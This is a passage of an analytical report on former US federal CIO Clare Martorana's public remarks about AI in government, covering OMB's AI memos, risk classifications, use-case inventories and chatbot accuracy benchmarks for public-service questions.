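# Clare Martorana's public remarks on AI in the US federal government, 2023 to 2025

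## Martorana's office and the record of her remarks

Clare Martorana was the US federal chief information officer (CIO) from March 2021 to January 2025. The federal CIO heads technology policy for US agencies from within the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that issues binding management rules to them. During her last two years there, OMB wrote the first binding government-wide rules on how agencies may use artificial intelligence (AI), and Martorana chaired the council of agency officials who had to apply them. In that time she discussed AI in interviews, at conferences, and in official articles and press statements under her name.

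Martorana came to AI policy as a specialist in online services. Her official biography, the Technology Modernization Fund's *Clare Martorana*, does not mention AI. It lists senior posts at WebMD and a period as president of Everyday Health, both commercial health websites, before she entered government. In 2016 she joined the Department of Veterans Affairs through the US Digital Service, a program that brings technologists into government for limited tours. She had not expected to stay past her first tour, according to Global Government Forum's *‘Focus on the customer is the rallying point’* (2023). She then spent about two years as CIO of the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency. The White House's *President Biden Announces Key Hire for the Office of Management and Budget* (2021) introduced her as someone who had spent her career simplifying people's digital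 dealings with businesses and government.

### What a federal CIO can and cannot do

The president appoints the federal CIO without a Senate vote, as MeriTalk's *Martorana Offers Transition Tips* explains. The job covers technology spending, IT policy and planning for IT investments, according to MeriTalk's description of her successor's duties. Much of the output is memos, and OMB issued 20 on federal technology in four years, according to Federal News Network's *Why OMB’s human-centered policy design effort is paying off*.

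In London, Martorana gave her fullest account of her office's work, which appears in Global Government Forum's *US federal CIO Clare Martorana on ‘human-centred policymaking’* (2024). Her office takes laws from Congress and executive orders from the president and must "translate them for the federal ecosystem". That ecosystem has about 430 agencies and bureaus, each at its own stage of modernizing.

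The federal CIO does not run agencies' systems. Under standing OMB rules, each agency's own CIO has to assess its systems for security and privacy risks, as Martorana pointed out in *The Top 10 Things Federal Technology Leaders Should Know* (2023), an article with Conrad Stosz, her office's director of AI. Congress controls the money, and in her farewell interview, Global Government Forum's *The power of partnerships* (2025), Martorana called the budget process for digital transformation "challenging, full stop". She had a say over some of the money as chair of the board of the Technology Modernization Fund, a central fund for agency technology projects. The interview article also describes a study for which Global Government Forum interviewed 13 members of the government's CIO Council. Its recommendations included steps to increase the federal CIO's authority, so the people closest to the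 post do not seem to have thought it had enough.

Martorana's office could write rules and convene agencies. To convene them, she relied on the 24 large agencies named in the Chief Financial Officers Act. She told Global Government Forum that working with these agencies gave her office "a really important convening authority" and helped it learn quickly what agencies were struggling with.

Martorana used the term "human-centered policymaking" for writing guidance around what agencies can actually carry out. In the London interview, she said federal policy tends to assume that every agency already has whatever it needs to comply, and added, "That's not true." Her office therefore tried to listen first and to write rules that allowed for the particular obstacles each agency faced. The idea borrows from human-centered design, the practice of building a product around its users, and treats the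 civil servants who must follow the guidance as the users.

During Martorana's time at Veterans Affairs, career staff rejected a digital team's new platform, vets.gov, partly because the name was not theirs. The team gave up its brand and merged the work into the department's own site. The 2023 draft AI rules that Martorana and Stosz explained also built on what was already in place. An agency could give the new AI duties to an official with the right expertise, expand an existing board's remit, and check AI systems through the security approval process it already ran.

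A rule limited to what agencies can manage may leave out something useful. When an early version of the AI memo went round the agencies in 2023, sources told Federal News Network that OMB had streamlined some requirements and dropped parts on workforce training. This does not show that feasibility was the reason. The office listened to the 24 large agencies, which gave the "primary use case", in Martorana's phrase, and the guidance then reached the smaller ones "so that they can come along". Small agencies have the least staff and money, so one might have expected a method built on capacity to start with them.

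### From the order to the memorandum

Her shorthand for the two main documents of the period was that the president's executive order was "the what" and OMB's policy "the how".

The order was Executive Order 14110, which set out how the government wanted AI to be developed and used safely. President Biden signed it on October 30, 2023, and the Federal Register (2023) published it two days later. It reached well beyond her office. Agencies had more than 100 tasks under it for 2024 alone, according to OMB's *2024 Impact Report* (2024). The most important instructions for the government's own use of AI were that OMB issue guidance within 150 days and that an interagency council coordinate the work.

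OMB sent agency technology leaders a draft around the beginning of September, with comments due by September 8, Federal News Network reported. So some of "the how" was written before the president had signed "the what". On November 1, OMB's director, Shalanda Young, sent a proposed memo to the heads of agencies, MeriTalk reported. The public had until December 5 to comment, according to *OMB Proposes Far Reaching AI Risk Management Guidance Following AI Executive Order* (2023), a notice from the law firm Wiley. Martorana and Stosz published their explanation of the draft on December 11.

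The final version, M-24-10, came out on March 28, 2024, the 150th day. According to Forrester's *The New Chief Artificial Intelligence Officer Role*, it gave the large agencies 60 days to appoint a chief AI officer to strengthen governance of AI, promote its use and manage its risks. The law firm Mintz (2024) noted that agencies also had to name someone to lead on AI hiring and, with exceptions, release their AI models and code openly. The memo also required extra safeguards for uses of AI that affect people's rights or safety.

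The Chief AI Officer Council is older than the memo. OMB convened its first meeting on December 12, 2023, with the White House science office as vice chair, according to Akin's *OMB Kicks Off First Chief AI Officers Council Meeting* (2023). OMB later announced that Martorana would chair the council, as MeriTalk's *Meet the Expanded Roster of Federal Agency CAIOs* reported. The chair goes with the job of federal CIO. The CAIO Council's *About CAIOC* page describes the council as a "forum" in which chief AI officers coordinate, help one another comply with OMB's memos and share templates and good examples, and it does not describe any power for the chair to give orders to an agency.

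Martorana left office with the Biden administration in January 2025. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20 (US Code note, reproduced by CustomsMobile), and another order required officials to review everything done under 14110 (Federal Register, 2025). In April, OMB replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21, which kept much of the same strategy, according to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025). Martorana's successor, Greg Barbaccia, also became federal chief AI officer. OMB said his last day would be August 31, 2026, according to Federal News Network's *Federal CIO Barbaccia leaving in August* (2026).

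### The remarks, and how far to trust them

Martorana's spoken remarks are the best evidence of her own views, especially the earliest ones. When she spoke at an event in San Francisco in April 2023, reported by MeriTalk, the executive order was six months away and she had no AI memo to defend. Her enthusiasm for AI in that talk is therefore hard to attribute to an official line on a document. In the London interview, which came out a week after M-24-10, she was plainly presenting a policy.

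None of these remarks comes from a transcript, so the record depends on which sentences reporters chose to quote. Two accounts of one Washington event in April 2024 share no quotations on AI. FedScoop's *Federal CIO calls on Congress to fund Technology Modernization Fund* quoted her describing governance, risk and innovation as layers of an "AI cake". GovCIO Media's *Agencies Meet Key AI Goals Amid Call for More Experimentation* quoted her asking for a sandbox, a protected space where agencies without much money could learn about generative AI. Paraphrases are weaker evidence of what she said. FedScoop reported her saying that the council had reviewed a plan to speed up technology deployment by two years, but the wording is the reporter's and she gave no details.

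Articles under her name show the official position and what she was willing to sign, but they are weaker evidence of her private judgment, since official articles normally pass through staff and clearance. The one with Stosz reads as a guide to OMB's draft and contains hardly any opinion. The second, Martorana's *AI in Action* (2025), can be compared with her own speech, because she had discussed its subject, the AI use case inventory, with a reporter a few weeks before. The inventory is the yearly public list of how agencies report using AI, and it had just passed 1,700 entries. *AI in Action* presents the growth as a sign of rising "AI maturity" and of agencies' capacity for innovation. But in Federal News Network's *Trump administration’s AI team comes into focus* she said, "I don't celebrate 1,700 use cases, candidly." She added that it made her sad that agencies were each working out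 how to build a chat tool without learning from those that had moved faster.

The article and the interview are compatible, since agencies can use AI more and still waste effort by duplicating each other's work. But readers could not infer her complaint from the article alone, and where her speech and signed writing differ like this, the speech deserves more weight. She gave the interview weeks before leaving, which may have made it easier to be candid.

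Press statements are the weakest evidence of Martorana's own words. The General Services Administration (GSA), which hosts the Technology Modernization Fund, included statements from her in two releases. *Technology Modernization Fund seeking proposals for Artificial Intelligence projects* (2024) invited AI proposals, and *Technology Modernization Fund announces investments in nuclear safety and AI governance* (2024) announced $10 million for the US AI Safety Institute, a government body for testing AI models. In the second release, both Martorana and Laurie Locascio, the official over the institute, use the phrase "the science of AI safety". They may have chosen it independently, but a common drafter is more likely.

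The impact report's opening letter should be treated separately from its chapters, because Martorana signed the letter, while the chapters are her office's text. The letter includes the claim that the government was "setting the global standard" for the use of AI. The chapters were already out of date when the report came out. The AI chapter gives the number of use cases as over 700, in the same month that Federal News Network was reporting more than 1,700.

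In order of date, the record on AI runs as follows.

| Date | Occasion | Kind of evidence | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 25, 2023 | Talk in San Francisco | Spoken, reported | MeriTalk |
| December 11, 2023 | Article on the draft memo | Signed, with a co-author | Martorana and Stosz |
| February 8, 2024 | Call for AI proposals to the fund | Press statement | GSA |
| April 3, 2024 (published) | Interview in London | Spoken, reported | Global Government Forum |
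| April 16, 2024 | Talk in Washington, with interviews that week | Spoken, reported | FedScoop; GovCIO Media |
| July 19, 2024 | Award to the AI Safety Institute | Press statement | GSA |
| December 12, 2024 | Impact report | Signed letter, unsigned chapters | OMB |
| December 2024 | Interview on the inventory and the next administration | Spoken, reported | Federal News Network |
| January 15, 2025 | Article on the 2024 inventory | Signed | Martorana |
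| January 17, 2025 (published) | Farewell interview | Spoken, reported | Global Government Forum |

The table omits the executive order and the OMB memos because they state the policy of the administration she served, and how much of the wording was hers is unclear. When she said in London, "We tried to be very thoughtful in the executive order", "we" could have meant her office or the whole White House. She was a political appointee, as she told MeriTalk, so some public loyalty to the policy came with the post.

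AI was also a smaller part of her public remarks than this list suggests. Her long interview of May 2023 is about digital services and security. Asked late in 2024 what her successor should concentrate on, she named cybersecurity and modernization. Even *Driving Digital Transformation Across Government for Lasting Impact* (Martorana, 2024), the post that launched the impact report, does not mention AI. The only congressional hearing found, before the House Subcommittee on Government Operations, took place in 2022 and dealt with her office's IT operating plan.

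The latest remarks found are from her farewell interview in January 2025, where AI comes up only in passing. She may have spoken about AI since then, but no remarks from her were found on the revocation of the order or on the memo that replaced M-24-10.

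## Why she wanted agencies to use AI, and what she meant by trust

Martorana made her main case for AI in public services on April 25, 2023, at a San Francisco event that the Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, timed to coincide with the RSA security conference. In MeriTalk's report, most of her argument is about websites, and AI is mentioned only late in the piece.

It starts from why people visit. They come to finish a task, she said, and nobody browses government websites for fun. Traffic figures fit this. In the 2024 impact report, OMB put visits to federal websites at 1.7 billion a month and the time people spend on them at 80 million hours, which works out at just under three minutes a visit. (Short visits could also mean that people give up.)

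People looking for a government service usually start at an outside search engine. Martorana gave the example of someone typing "how do I apply for Medicare?" Medicare is the federal health insurance program mainly for people 65 and over. She said the search returned 260 million answers, "maybe a couple too many", when the person needs one correct answer. The searcher has to judge which of the top few results is official and up to date, though the number overstates the problem, because search engines rank the pages they count and many of those pages presumably agree.

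She also said that six agencies handle 80 percent of all government transactions, so AI could start with the top 100 questions that people ask them. In the remarks MeriTalk quoted, she did not name the six agencies, and it is unclear whether she meant 100 questions for each or 100 in total. She also did not explain why she moved from transactions to questions. The number of transactions may be a poor guide to the number of questions, since a routine payment may raise none and a death in the family can raise dozens.

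Some evidence suggests that demand is concentrated. After the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) improved its pages for first-time taxpayers, they drew over 100 million views within a month, nearly 30 percent of the site's traffic, according to OMB. Martorana also pointed to a foreign precedent in her May 2023 interview with Global Government Forum, citing the British Government Digital Service's work on the country's top 75 services.

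OMB does not credit AI with any of the improvement in the tax example, though, and civil servants could write 100 good answers by hand. AI could plausibly help by matching the many ways people phrase a question to the right answer, but Martorana did not say so explicitly. ChatGPT had been public for only five months when she spoke, and she referred to "basic" AI already on the market.

Even so, she was "super optimistic" because she thought AI would help government "leapfrog" toward better services. She also said that government needed "rules, regulations, and a framework" to use AI effectively. MeriTalk treated this as a qualifier to an enthusiastic talk, which seems fair because it takes up little of the reported speech.

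### Trust that a site is the government's

Martorana sometimes used "trust" to mean that people can tell a site really belongs to the government. At other times she meant that an answer is correct and current, or that government uses AI fairly and openly, which the rules on risk address.

In San Francisco she wanted consistent branding, so that people moving between agencies' websites would feel sure they were still dealing with the government. A year later, in London, she said, "Gone are the days of the bespoke website." Global Government Forum reported that she cited user research showing that people often do not notice the .gov at the end of a web address, especially on phones, so federal guidance put more weight on visual design.

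Anyone can copy a logo and a color scheme, but only government bodies can register a .gov address. People notice the design and overlook the address, which is stronger proof that a site is official. A common design helps visitors find their way around, but it also means a forger needs to copy only one template.

Her office had a plan that might have helped. According to the impact report, the office was working on ways for the public to verify independently that the government had published a piece of content, and it would share best practices with the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The plan appears in one of the report's unsigned chapters, with no method or date, and was published less than six weeks before the administration ended.

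One known method is a digital signature, a code attached to a file that software can check against the publisher's key. A signature can prove where a document or video came from even after someone has copied it to another site. It is much less useful for a chatbot's answer, because the chatbot rewords its sources and leaves no signed text to check. A link to the official page is the practical substitute in that case.

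The next administration pursued the branding idea more forcefully. In August 2025 President Trump created a National Design Studio, whose tasks include promoting standardized design across federal services, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025).

An official site can still give wrong answers. New York City's own MyCity chatbot told business owners that they could fire employees who reported harassment, and told restaurants that they could serve cheese a rat had bitten, as Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) recount in *CIVI*.

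### Trust that an answer is correct and current

In the London interview Martorana repeated the "one answer" idea and added that the answer should be "accurate, credible, timely and relevant". Agencies were then doing "a lot of housekeeping" on unused and outdated pages, and she gave AI as a reason. Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on whatever information is available, so a government page that is seven, eight or nine years old and that nobody has really updated is "informing how AI models are being built".

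Suppose an agency raised an income limit in 2020 but left its 2016 page online. A model could be trained on both figures and would not necessarily favor the newer one. It might then state the old limit confidently and without a date, whereas someone reading the page itself might notice its age. Taking the page down later would not correct models already trained on it.

This makes website upkeep part of AI policy, even for an agency that uses no AI. People were going to ask commercial chatbots about Medicare regardless of OMB's policy, and the government controls few of the inputs to the chatbots' answers besides its own web pages. The impact report's most concrete example of a cleanup is from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which archived more than 65 percent of its outdated or inaccessible material.

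This point is hard to reconcile with "leapfrog". If AI answers depend on well-kept pages, agencies cannot use AI to skip the dull work of maintaining them. Martorana seems to have recognized this by 2024, when she was also pressing for investment in older systems. Her claim about old pages is better and more careful than the one about leapfrogging.

Later evidence supports the worry but shifts the emphasis from training data to search. Many chatbots now search the web before they answer, so their answers depend on what they find as well as what they learned in training. Liu and colleagues studied why ten models with web search failed on questions about government services. They examined each model's searches and tested whether it could answer when given the right page. They attributed 72.1 percent of the failures to retrieval rather than gaps in what the models had learned. For an agency,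 making current pages easy for a search to find is therefore more urgent than worrying about old training data.

However, models differ greatly in how often they search. Google's Gemini 3 Flash searched on only 13.5 percent of the questions and otherwise relied on its training, so a nine-year-old page could still lead it to a wrong answer. DeepSeek V3.2 searched on 99.8 percent but answered only about half the questions correctly. The study did not count how many errors came from outdated pages, so the size of the effect Martorana described is unknown.

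### One answer when the question depends on the person

"How do I apply for Medicare?" is an easy case for her argument because the procedure is much the same for most people. "Should I sign up for Medicare now?" is harder because the answer depends on factors such as the person's age and whether they have health coverage through a current job.

Martorana had described a similar problem in the May 2023 interview. People about to retire have to deal with Social Security for a pension and Medicare for health insurance, on different websites and at different times. The number of people signed up differs between the two programs by about one million. She called this a design challenge and talked about people who "don't know to check the other box".

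Some of that million have probably missed a step, but surely not all of them. People can claim a Social Security pension from 62, while most cannot get Medicare until 65, and some have good reasons to delay one or the other. Telling the whole million to sign up would therefore be bad advice for some of them. But a retiree who asks only about the pension could get an accurate answer and still miss Medicare.

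Chatbots have trouble even with questions that have one correct answer. Liu and colleagues built their test from 576 official web pages in the United States, Canada and Australia, covering federal, state or provincial, and local government. An AI model wrote multiple-choice questions from the pages, and 4,097 remained after two researchers checked every one. Each question has eight options, and a model scores only if it picks all the correct ones and no others. Because every question concerns a single jurisdiction and has one correct answer there, whether that is one option or several, the test is close to the task Martorana set in San Francisco.

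The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 78.28 percent right, and the worst, Claude Haiku 4.5, got 45.45 percent. Five people who each answered 150 of the questions, with a search engine and no time limit, averaged 92.67 percent. The ten models averaged 65.6 percent on federal questions, 56.7 percent on local ones, and 63.4 percent on US questions at all levels.

The scoring is strict, so a model that finds only two of three correct options gets no credit. The models date from 2025 and early 2026, and newer ones may well do better. Even so, these results are evidence against the version of "one answer" in which people just ask a general chatbot. They fit Martorana's diagnosis better, because careful people with a search engine did well, which suggests that the right answers are mostly online and the difficulty is getting to them.

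A British test comes closer to the hard case because each question has an invented asker, with an age group, income level, region and other traits. For *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026) used a model to generate 22,066 questions and answers from pages on gov.uk, the British government's single website. A typical question, according to the Open Data Institute, is how to apply for Universal Credit, a British welfare benefit.

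They then scored 11 models on factual accuracy, answer length and how often they declined to answer. Accuracy varied widely from answer to answer, the answers were long, and the models seldom declined. That is a bad combination for benefits questions, because a model that is accurate on average can still give a particular person a badly wrong answer without warning. One weakness of the test is that a model wrote the reference answers and human reviewers checked a sample of only 100.

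A government can do better by limiting what its chatbot draws on. Martorana admired GOV.UK for its plain language and its focus on key services. Britain has since added GOV.UK Chat, which answers only from the site's published guidance. Its developers report in *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) that accuracy rose from 76 percent in their first benchmark to 90 percent. The chatbot launched in May 2026 after pilots with more than 10,000 users, according to Public Sector Network's *The model is not the service*.

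The government measured the 90 percent itself, using its own questions, so the figure cannot be compared with the scores in *CIVI*. When the chatbot made errors, it often answered some parts of a question and missed others, like the retiree who gets the pension right but misses the health insurance.

The United States now has something close to what Martorana described, under a different president. The White House launched America.gov on September 29, 2026, with a chat box and the slogan "29,000 websites into one". Scribner (2026) reports in *Everything to know about America.gov, Trump's new AI website* that the site takes its answers from official websites and links to them. Robles (2026) reports in *White House launches AI-powered ‘America.gov’ digital front door* that President Trump also signed an order requiring agencies to connect many of their services to it. Neither article traces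 the site to Martorana's remarks.

It also shows that the idea assumes the official answer is the right one. That is nearly always true of a filing deadline, but on vaccines, America.gov's answers cite agencies run by the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who disputes much of what doctors say about vaccines. For *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, Gounder (2026) asked the site 37 questions about vaccines, autism and other subjects, and found errors as well as correct answers. Scribner notes that at launch the site said Joe Biden had won the 2020 election. It later began declining some political questions. Readers can at least compare sources among 260 million search results, but with a single answer they depend heavily on whoever maintains it.

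Martorana's argument holds in the hard case only if "one answer" means one answer for each person, which requires the system to have facts about that person. In her San Francisco talk, she said she hoped people would one day have a single account that would draw on records at Social Security, Veterans Affairs and the IRS and put them "in a frame about you". This account could tell a retiree about both applications, but it is the most distant part of her plan and would bring sensitive records together behind one login.

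America.gov instead invites people to give their dates, state and circumstances, and it does not require an account. But people can offer only the facts they know are relevant, and a retiree who does not know that job coverage matters will not mention it. So the system has to ask follow-up questions and withhold an answer when it lacks the facts. Refusing whole subjects is a cruder safeguard. When Axios asked one of the site's own suggested questions, about investing in a child's future, the chatbot said it could not give investment, tax or legal advice, then listed some common methods anyway.

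Supporting her argument would also require accuracy figures for questions whose answers depend on personal facts, and none of the scores above isolates those questions. All Tech Is Human's *The Missing Ingredient in Government AI* proposes publicly testing leading models on benefits eligibility, and its author has started with SNAP, the federal food assistance program. The paper also reports that 50 percent of residents are uncomfortable with agencies using AI for public services, up from 45 percent a year earlier.

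## Which uses carry risk, and who answers for it

The risk from an agency's AI depends mostly on what the agency uses it to decide. In their December 2023 article on OMB's draft rules, Martorana and Stosz wrote that agencies would not need the new safeguards every time they used AI. Auto-correct and noise-cancelling headphones contain AI, for example, but using them doesn't require an impact assessment. Their rule of thumb was that the safeguards apply when an agency uses AI to "control or meaningfully influence" the outcome of a consequential action or decision.

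The same software can therefore count as risky in one use and not in another. OMB's *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024), which replies to comments on the draft, gives the example of a program that summarizes text. Staff might use it on news articles or on veterans' applications for benefits, and an error matters far more in the applications.

The draft put risky uses into two categories, rights-impacting and safety-impacting. OMB narrowed both in the final memo, M-24-10 (Young, 2024).

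| Category | Draft, November 2023 | M-24-10, March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Rights-impacting AI | Its output is "a basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material or similarly significant effect on a person's or community's civil rights, liberties, privacy, equal opportunities or access to critical services | Its output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action about a specific person or entity, with a legal, material, binding or similarly significant effect on the same interests |
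| Safety-impacting AI | It could "meaningfully impact" the safety of human life or well-being, the climate or environment, critical infrastructure, or strategic assets | Its output produces an action, or is "a principal basis" for a decision, that could "significantly impact" the safety of the same things |

The word "principal" matters most. Suppose a model scores benefit claims for signs of fraud, and an official reads the score along with the file before stopping a payment. The score is plainly a basis for the decision, but whether it is a principal one depends on how much weight the official gave it, which outsiders can hardly check.

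M-24-10 partly makes up for this by listing uses that it presumes to be risky, including fraud detection in government services. The list applies where AI would "control or significantly influence" the outcome, which is close to the rule of thumb in the article. But an agency's chief AI officer can remove a listed use from the category by documenting that it does not meet the definition, and the word "principal" matters again in that decision.

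For uses in either category, agencies had until December 1, 2024 to put the safeguards in place or stop using the AI. They had to assess its purpose, benefits, risks and data in writing, test it in realistic conditions, and have someone who had not helped develop it review the results. They then had to monitor the AI, train staff and have a human review it at least once a year. For rights-impacting uses, agencies also had to check for discrimination, consult the people affected by the AI and notify those it affected negatively. Where practicable, they had to offer an appeal to a human and a way to opt out.

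Martorana and Stosz applied similar reasoning to generative AI, which produces text or images on request. They advised agencies to limit access to particular services after a risk assessment instead of banning all of them. This is sensible, but the risk comes from what employees do with a service once they have access. Someone cleared to use a chatbot for emails can paste a benefits application into it. Agencies therefore also need rules on use, which the article suggested they write, as several had already done for facial recognition.

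### From auto-correct to disability claims

Auto-correct is easy to classify as low-risk because a judge who uses it to type a ruling has normally already reached the decision, and correcting the spelling does not change who gets paid.

In her January 2025 article on the AI use case inventory, Martorana wrote that the Social Security Administration was using AI to help disability adjudicators with the "quality, speed, and consistency" of their decisions. She did not name the tool or give its risk category.

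The National Academy of Social Insurance's *Phase One Report* (2025), by a task force on AI in disability benefits, describes two of several candidates. Insight checks judges' draft rulings for weaknesses and inconsistencies. IMAGEN organizes a claimant's medical records and highlights key evidence for the state examiner who makes the first decision. The Social Security Administration (2024) lists another candidate, a model that predicts which applications are very likely to succeed so that staff can process those first.

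Martorana's description seems to fit Insight best. Insight resembles auto-correct because it works on a draft the judge has already written. But if a flag leads the judge to reconsider a denial, the software has influenced the outcome and the rule of thumb would cover it, though few people would call the software the principal basis for the ruling.

IMAGEN may be the riskier tool, even though it looks like a filing aid. A medical file can exceed 1,000 pages, so examiners have good reason to rely on whatever the software finds. The academy warns that if AI finds only evidence in a claimant's favor, examiners may treat a lack of findings as a reason to deny the claim. The model that picks out likely approvals mainly affects how long people wait, which also matters because a first decision took 231 days as of August 2024.

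The Social Security Administration classified nine of its 23 reported uses as rights- or safety-impacting, according to OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2025). The summary doesn't name the nine, so it doesn't show how the agency classified the tool in Martorana's example. But M-24-10's list includes eligibility decisions, so a tool that significantly influences them is presumed to be rights-impacting unless the chief AI officer documents otherwise.

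The agency also told the task force that it might use generative AI to help write its decisions. Software that drafts the reasons for a denial before an adjudicator has settled on them is very different from auto-correct, even if both count as writing aids.

### "Everyone's job"

In the London interview, published in April 2024, Global Government Forum quoted Martorana as saying that AI was not only a matter of the CIO managing software, because "it's everyone's job to manage the risk related to it." With the disability tools, for example, a CIO can tell whether IMAGEN is secure and running, but examiners and doctors are more likely to notice if it keeps missing signs of a mental illness.

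M-24-10 required each of the 24 large agencies to convene a board, with its deputy secretary as chair and its chief AI officer as vice chair. The members had to include officials for IT, privacy, civil rights, law and budget, among others, as well as people from the offices that run programs. The draft memo had the boards meeting every quarter, but the final version reduced this to twice a year. Martorana described the Chief AI Officer Council as a higher level of the same system.

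One objection to making risk everyone's job is that nobody then has to answer for it. Some commenters on the draft wanted agencies to name the officer responsible for each part of their compliance plans and for each significant decision in carrying them out. OMB refused, saying that chief AI officers were already responsible for the plans and that a fixed list of names would cause confusion as staff changed.

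That reply is better than it sounds. Everyone is supposed to look for problems, but M-24-10 assigns the most important decisions to one person, the agency's chief AI officer. Only that officer can waive a safeguard or take a listed use out of the risky categories, and the officer cannot delegate either power. The head of the agency remains responsible for overall compliance.

It is much less clear what happens if that person approves something they shouldn't. Commenters also asked OMB to tie agencies' budgets to compliance, but OMB would not commit to that in advance. The chief AI officer has to both promote the benefits of AI, inside and outside the agency, and police its risks. The same officer could carry out the "independent" evaluation of a system if they had not been directly involved in developing it. An agency could also give the post to its existing CIO, which would return much of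 the risk to the one official Martorana wanted to move it from.

The academy suggested several forms of outside oversight for Social Security, including an independent group to evaluate the agency's AI. Such oversight would improve accountability more than publishing the names of more insiders.

### Safeguards before use, and 206 extensions

Martorana wrote in her January 2025 article that some 37 agencies had reported more than 1,700 uses of AI, and that about 13 percent of these could affect people's rights or safety. The federal CIO Council's page, *2024 AI Use Case Inventory* (2024), gives the number of such uses as 227.

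| Safeguard | Share in the article | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment completed | Over 80 percent | At least 182 of 227 |
| Independent evaluation completed | Over 70 percent | At least 159 of 227 |
| Appeal or opt-out in place (rights-impacting uses only) | Nearly half | At most 113 |

The last figure is a maximum, because the article does not specify how many of the 227 were rights-impacting. Up to 45 uses had no completed impact assessment, and up to 68 had no independent evaluation.

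Martorana wrote that agencies had to implement "concrete safeguards before use" for these uses, but that OMB had granted extensions "in select cases". According to the CIO Council's page, 206 of the 227 uses, or 91 percent, had an extension of up to a year. "Select" was therefore misleading, although she did tell readers where to find more about the extensions.

Many uses with an extension already had some safeguards. If at least 182 uses had an impact assessment and 206 had an extension, then at least 161 had both. Many agencies were probably missing only some of the required practices. They most often asked for more time to do independent evaluations, deal with emerging risks and complete impact assessments, and they had to explain how they would limit the risks in the meantime. Some of the 206 may have been plans that nobody was using yet. But OMB considered, among other things, whether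 critical services would suffer if the AI had to go offline, so some of these systems must have been running in December 2024 without all the practices the rule required before use.

Martorana's 13 percent figure was also soon out of date. By January 23, 2025, eight days after the article, OMB's inventory had grown to 2,133 uses at 41 agencies, and 351 of them, or 16 percent, affected rights or safety. The number affecting rights or safety had risen by 124, exactly the number that the Department of Justice reported. In December, Burgan reported for MeriTalk that Veterans Affairs had the most such uses, with 145, followed by Homeland Security with 34, so Justice's figures must have arrived later. Martorana's percentage therefore appears to have left out the department with the second-largest number of these uses, and in law enforcement a wrong match or prediction can deprive people of their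 freedom.

### Whether AI use had doubled

Martorana also wrote that agencies had "more than doubled their AI use" in a year. The number of entries certainly more than doubled. FedScoop counted 1,757 public entries, up from 710 in the previous list, though Burgan gave the earlier figure as 757.

Inventory entries are a poor measure of use, though. OMB's *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024) required agencies to report planned uses once they had funding or an approved plan, to keep retired uses on the list, marked as no longer in use, and to "err on the side of inclusion" when unsure. FedScoop noted that the inventories had been inconsistent over the years and that the administration had expanded the process for 2024.

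Older figures show how much the counting can vary. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, listed figures for fiscal year 2022 that add up to 1,241 uses. That would mean federal AI use fell by about 40 percent by the 2023 list and then more than doubled, which is hard to believe. NASA's count fell from 390 in the 2022 figures to 18 in the 2024 inventory, probably because the 2024 rules left out most research. The Justice Department's count rose from four to 240 between the same two lists.

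AI use probably grew in 2024, since generative AI was reaching ordinary offices around then. But the inventory cannot show by how much, and it counts a tool once whether one analyst or a whole department uses it.

### Too much procedure or too little

Critics of the draft disagreed about whether it was too strict or too lenient. Adi, writing for the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, called the definition of rights-impacting AI very broad and argued that the extra requirements would discourage agencies from adopting useful technology. Jennifer Pahlka, a former White House technology official whom the academy quotes, warned of a "cascade of rigidity", in which rules harden as they pass down an organization. She argued that an agency that tolerates no risk ends up doing nothing new, and that "stasis has its own risks".

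OMB conceded much to this side. It narrowed the definitions, removed some uses from the list and added others, and moved the deadline from August to December.

Civil liberties groups thought agencies had too much freedom. The ACLU (2023) asked OMB to limit agencies' discretion to waive or otherwise avoid the requirements. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Priorities for Office of Management and Budget Memorandum on Agency Use of AI* (2024) called for agencies to briefly justify how they classified each use and explain each waiver. OMB kept the waivers but required chief AI officers to recertify them every year and publish a summary with reasons. It required the same when an officer removed a listed use from the risky categories. Agencies did not have to publish reasons for deciding that an unlisted use was harmless.

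The inventory gives some support to the complaint about self-classification. Veterans Affairs put 145 of its 229 uses in the risky categories, and the Department of Health and Human Services put four of its 271 there. The difference may be justified, since Veterans Affairs treats patients in its own hospitals and much of the health department's work is research and administration. Still, four is surprisingly low for a department that oversees Medicare, and a published reason for each classification would have let outsiders judge it.

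The evidence that the rules slowed agencies down is weaker. The 206 extensions suggest that eight months was too short to do all the paperwork, but an extension let an agency keep using its AI. Pahlka's concern is harder to test, because projects that agencies never started would not appear in an inventory.

### What M-25-21 kept and changed

OMB replaced M-24-10 in April 2025, before the one-year extensions could run out, so agencies never faced the final deadline under the original rules.

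M-25-21, issued under Trump, kept the chief AI officers, the governance boards, the compliance plans, the yearly inventories and the power to waive safeguards. It merged the two risk categories into one, "high-impact AI", which still depended on whether the AI's output was a "principal basis" for a decision. OMB had narrowed that wording under Biden. Agencies still had to test high-impact AI, assess its effects, monitor it and give people a way to appeal, with a new deadline of April 2026.

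The new memo, M-25-21, dropped the separate duties to check for discrimination, to notify people after a decision against them and to let them opt out. It also exempted small pilot projects from the safeguards if the chief AI officer certified and tracked them. Appeals and opt-outs had been the weakest result in Martorana's article, and of the two, the memo required only appeals.

The Social Security Administration still publishes an AI strategy, a compliance plan and an inventory under M-25-21, according to its page *Super intelligence at Social Security*. The page now calls AI "super intelligence" and says the agency has used it for more than 20 years. The latest inventory covers both current and planned uses, so its length still doesn't show how much AI the agency runs.

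## Staff, money and old systems as conditions for AI

An agency that has sorted its AI uses by risk still needs people who can run them, money that lasts past the first version, and computer systems the AI can work with. Martorana raised all three needs in the April 2024 London interview. She was mostly describing what agencies need for good digital services in general, so applying her remarks to AI takes some inference, which seems fair because AI was among her examples.

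### Hiring, retraining and the losses of 2025

Martorana said agencies could get the skills they lacked by hiring or by retraining existing staff. She said these staff "have so much knowledge and so much experience", even if some are less fluent than a person fresh from a big technology company. Global Government Forum also reported a plan to match "digital natives" new to government with colleagues who had been in their posts longer.

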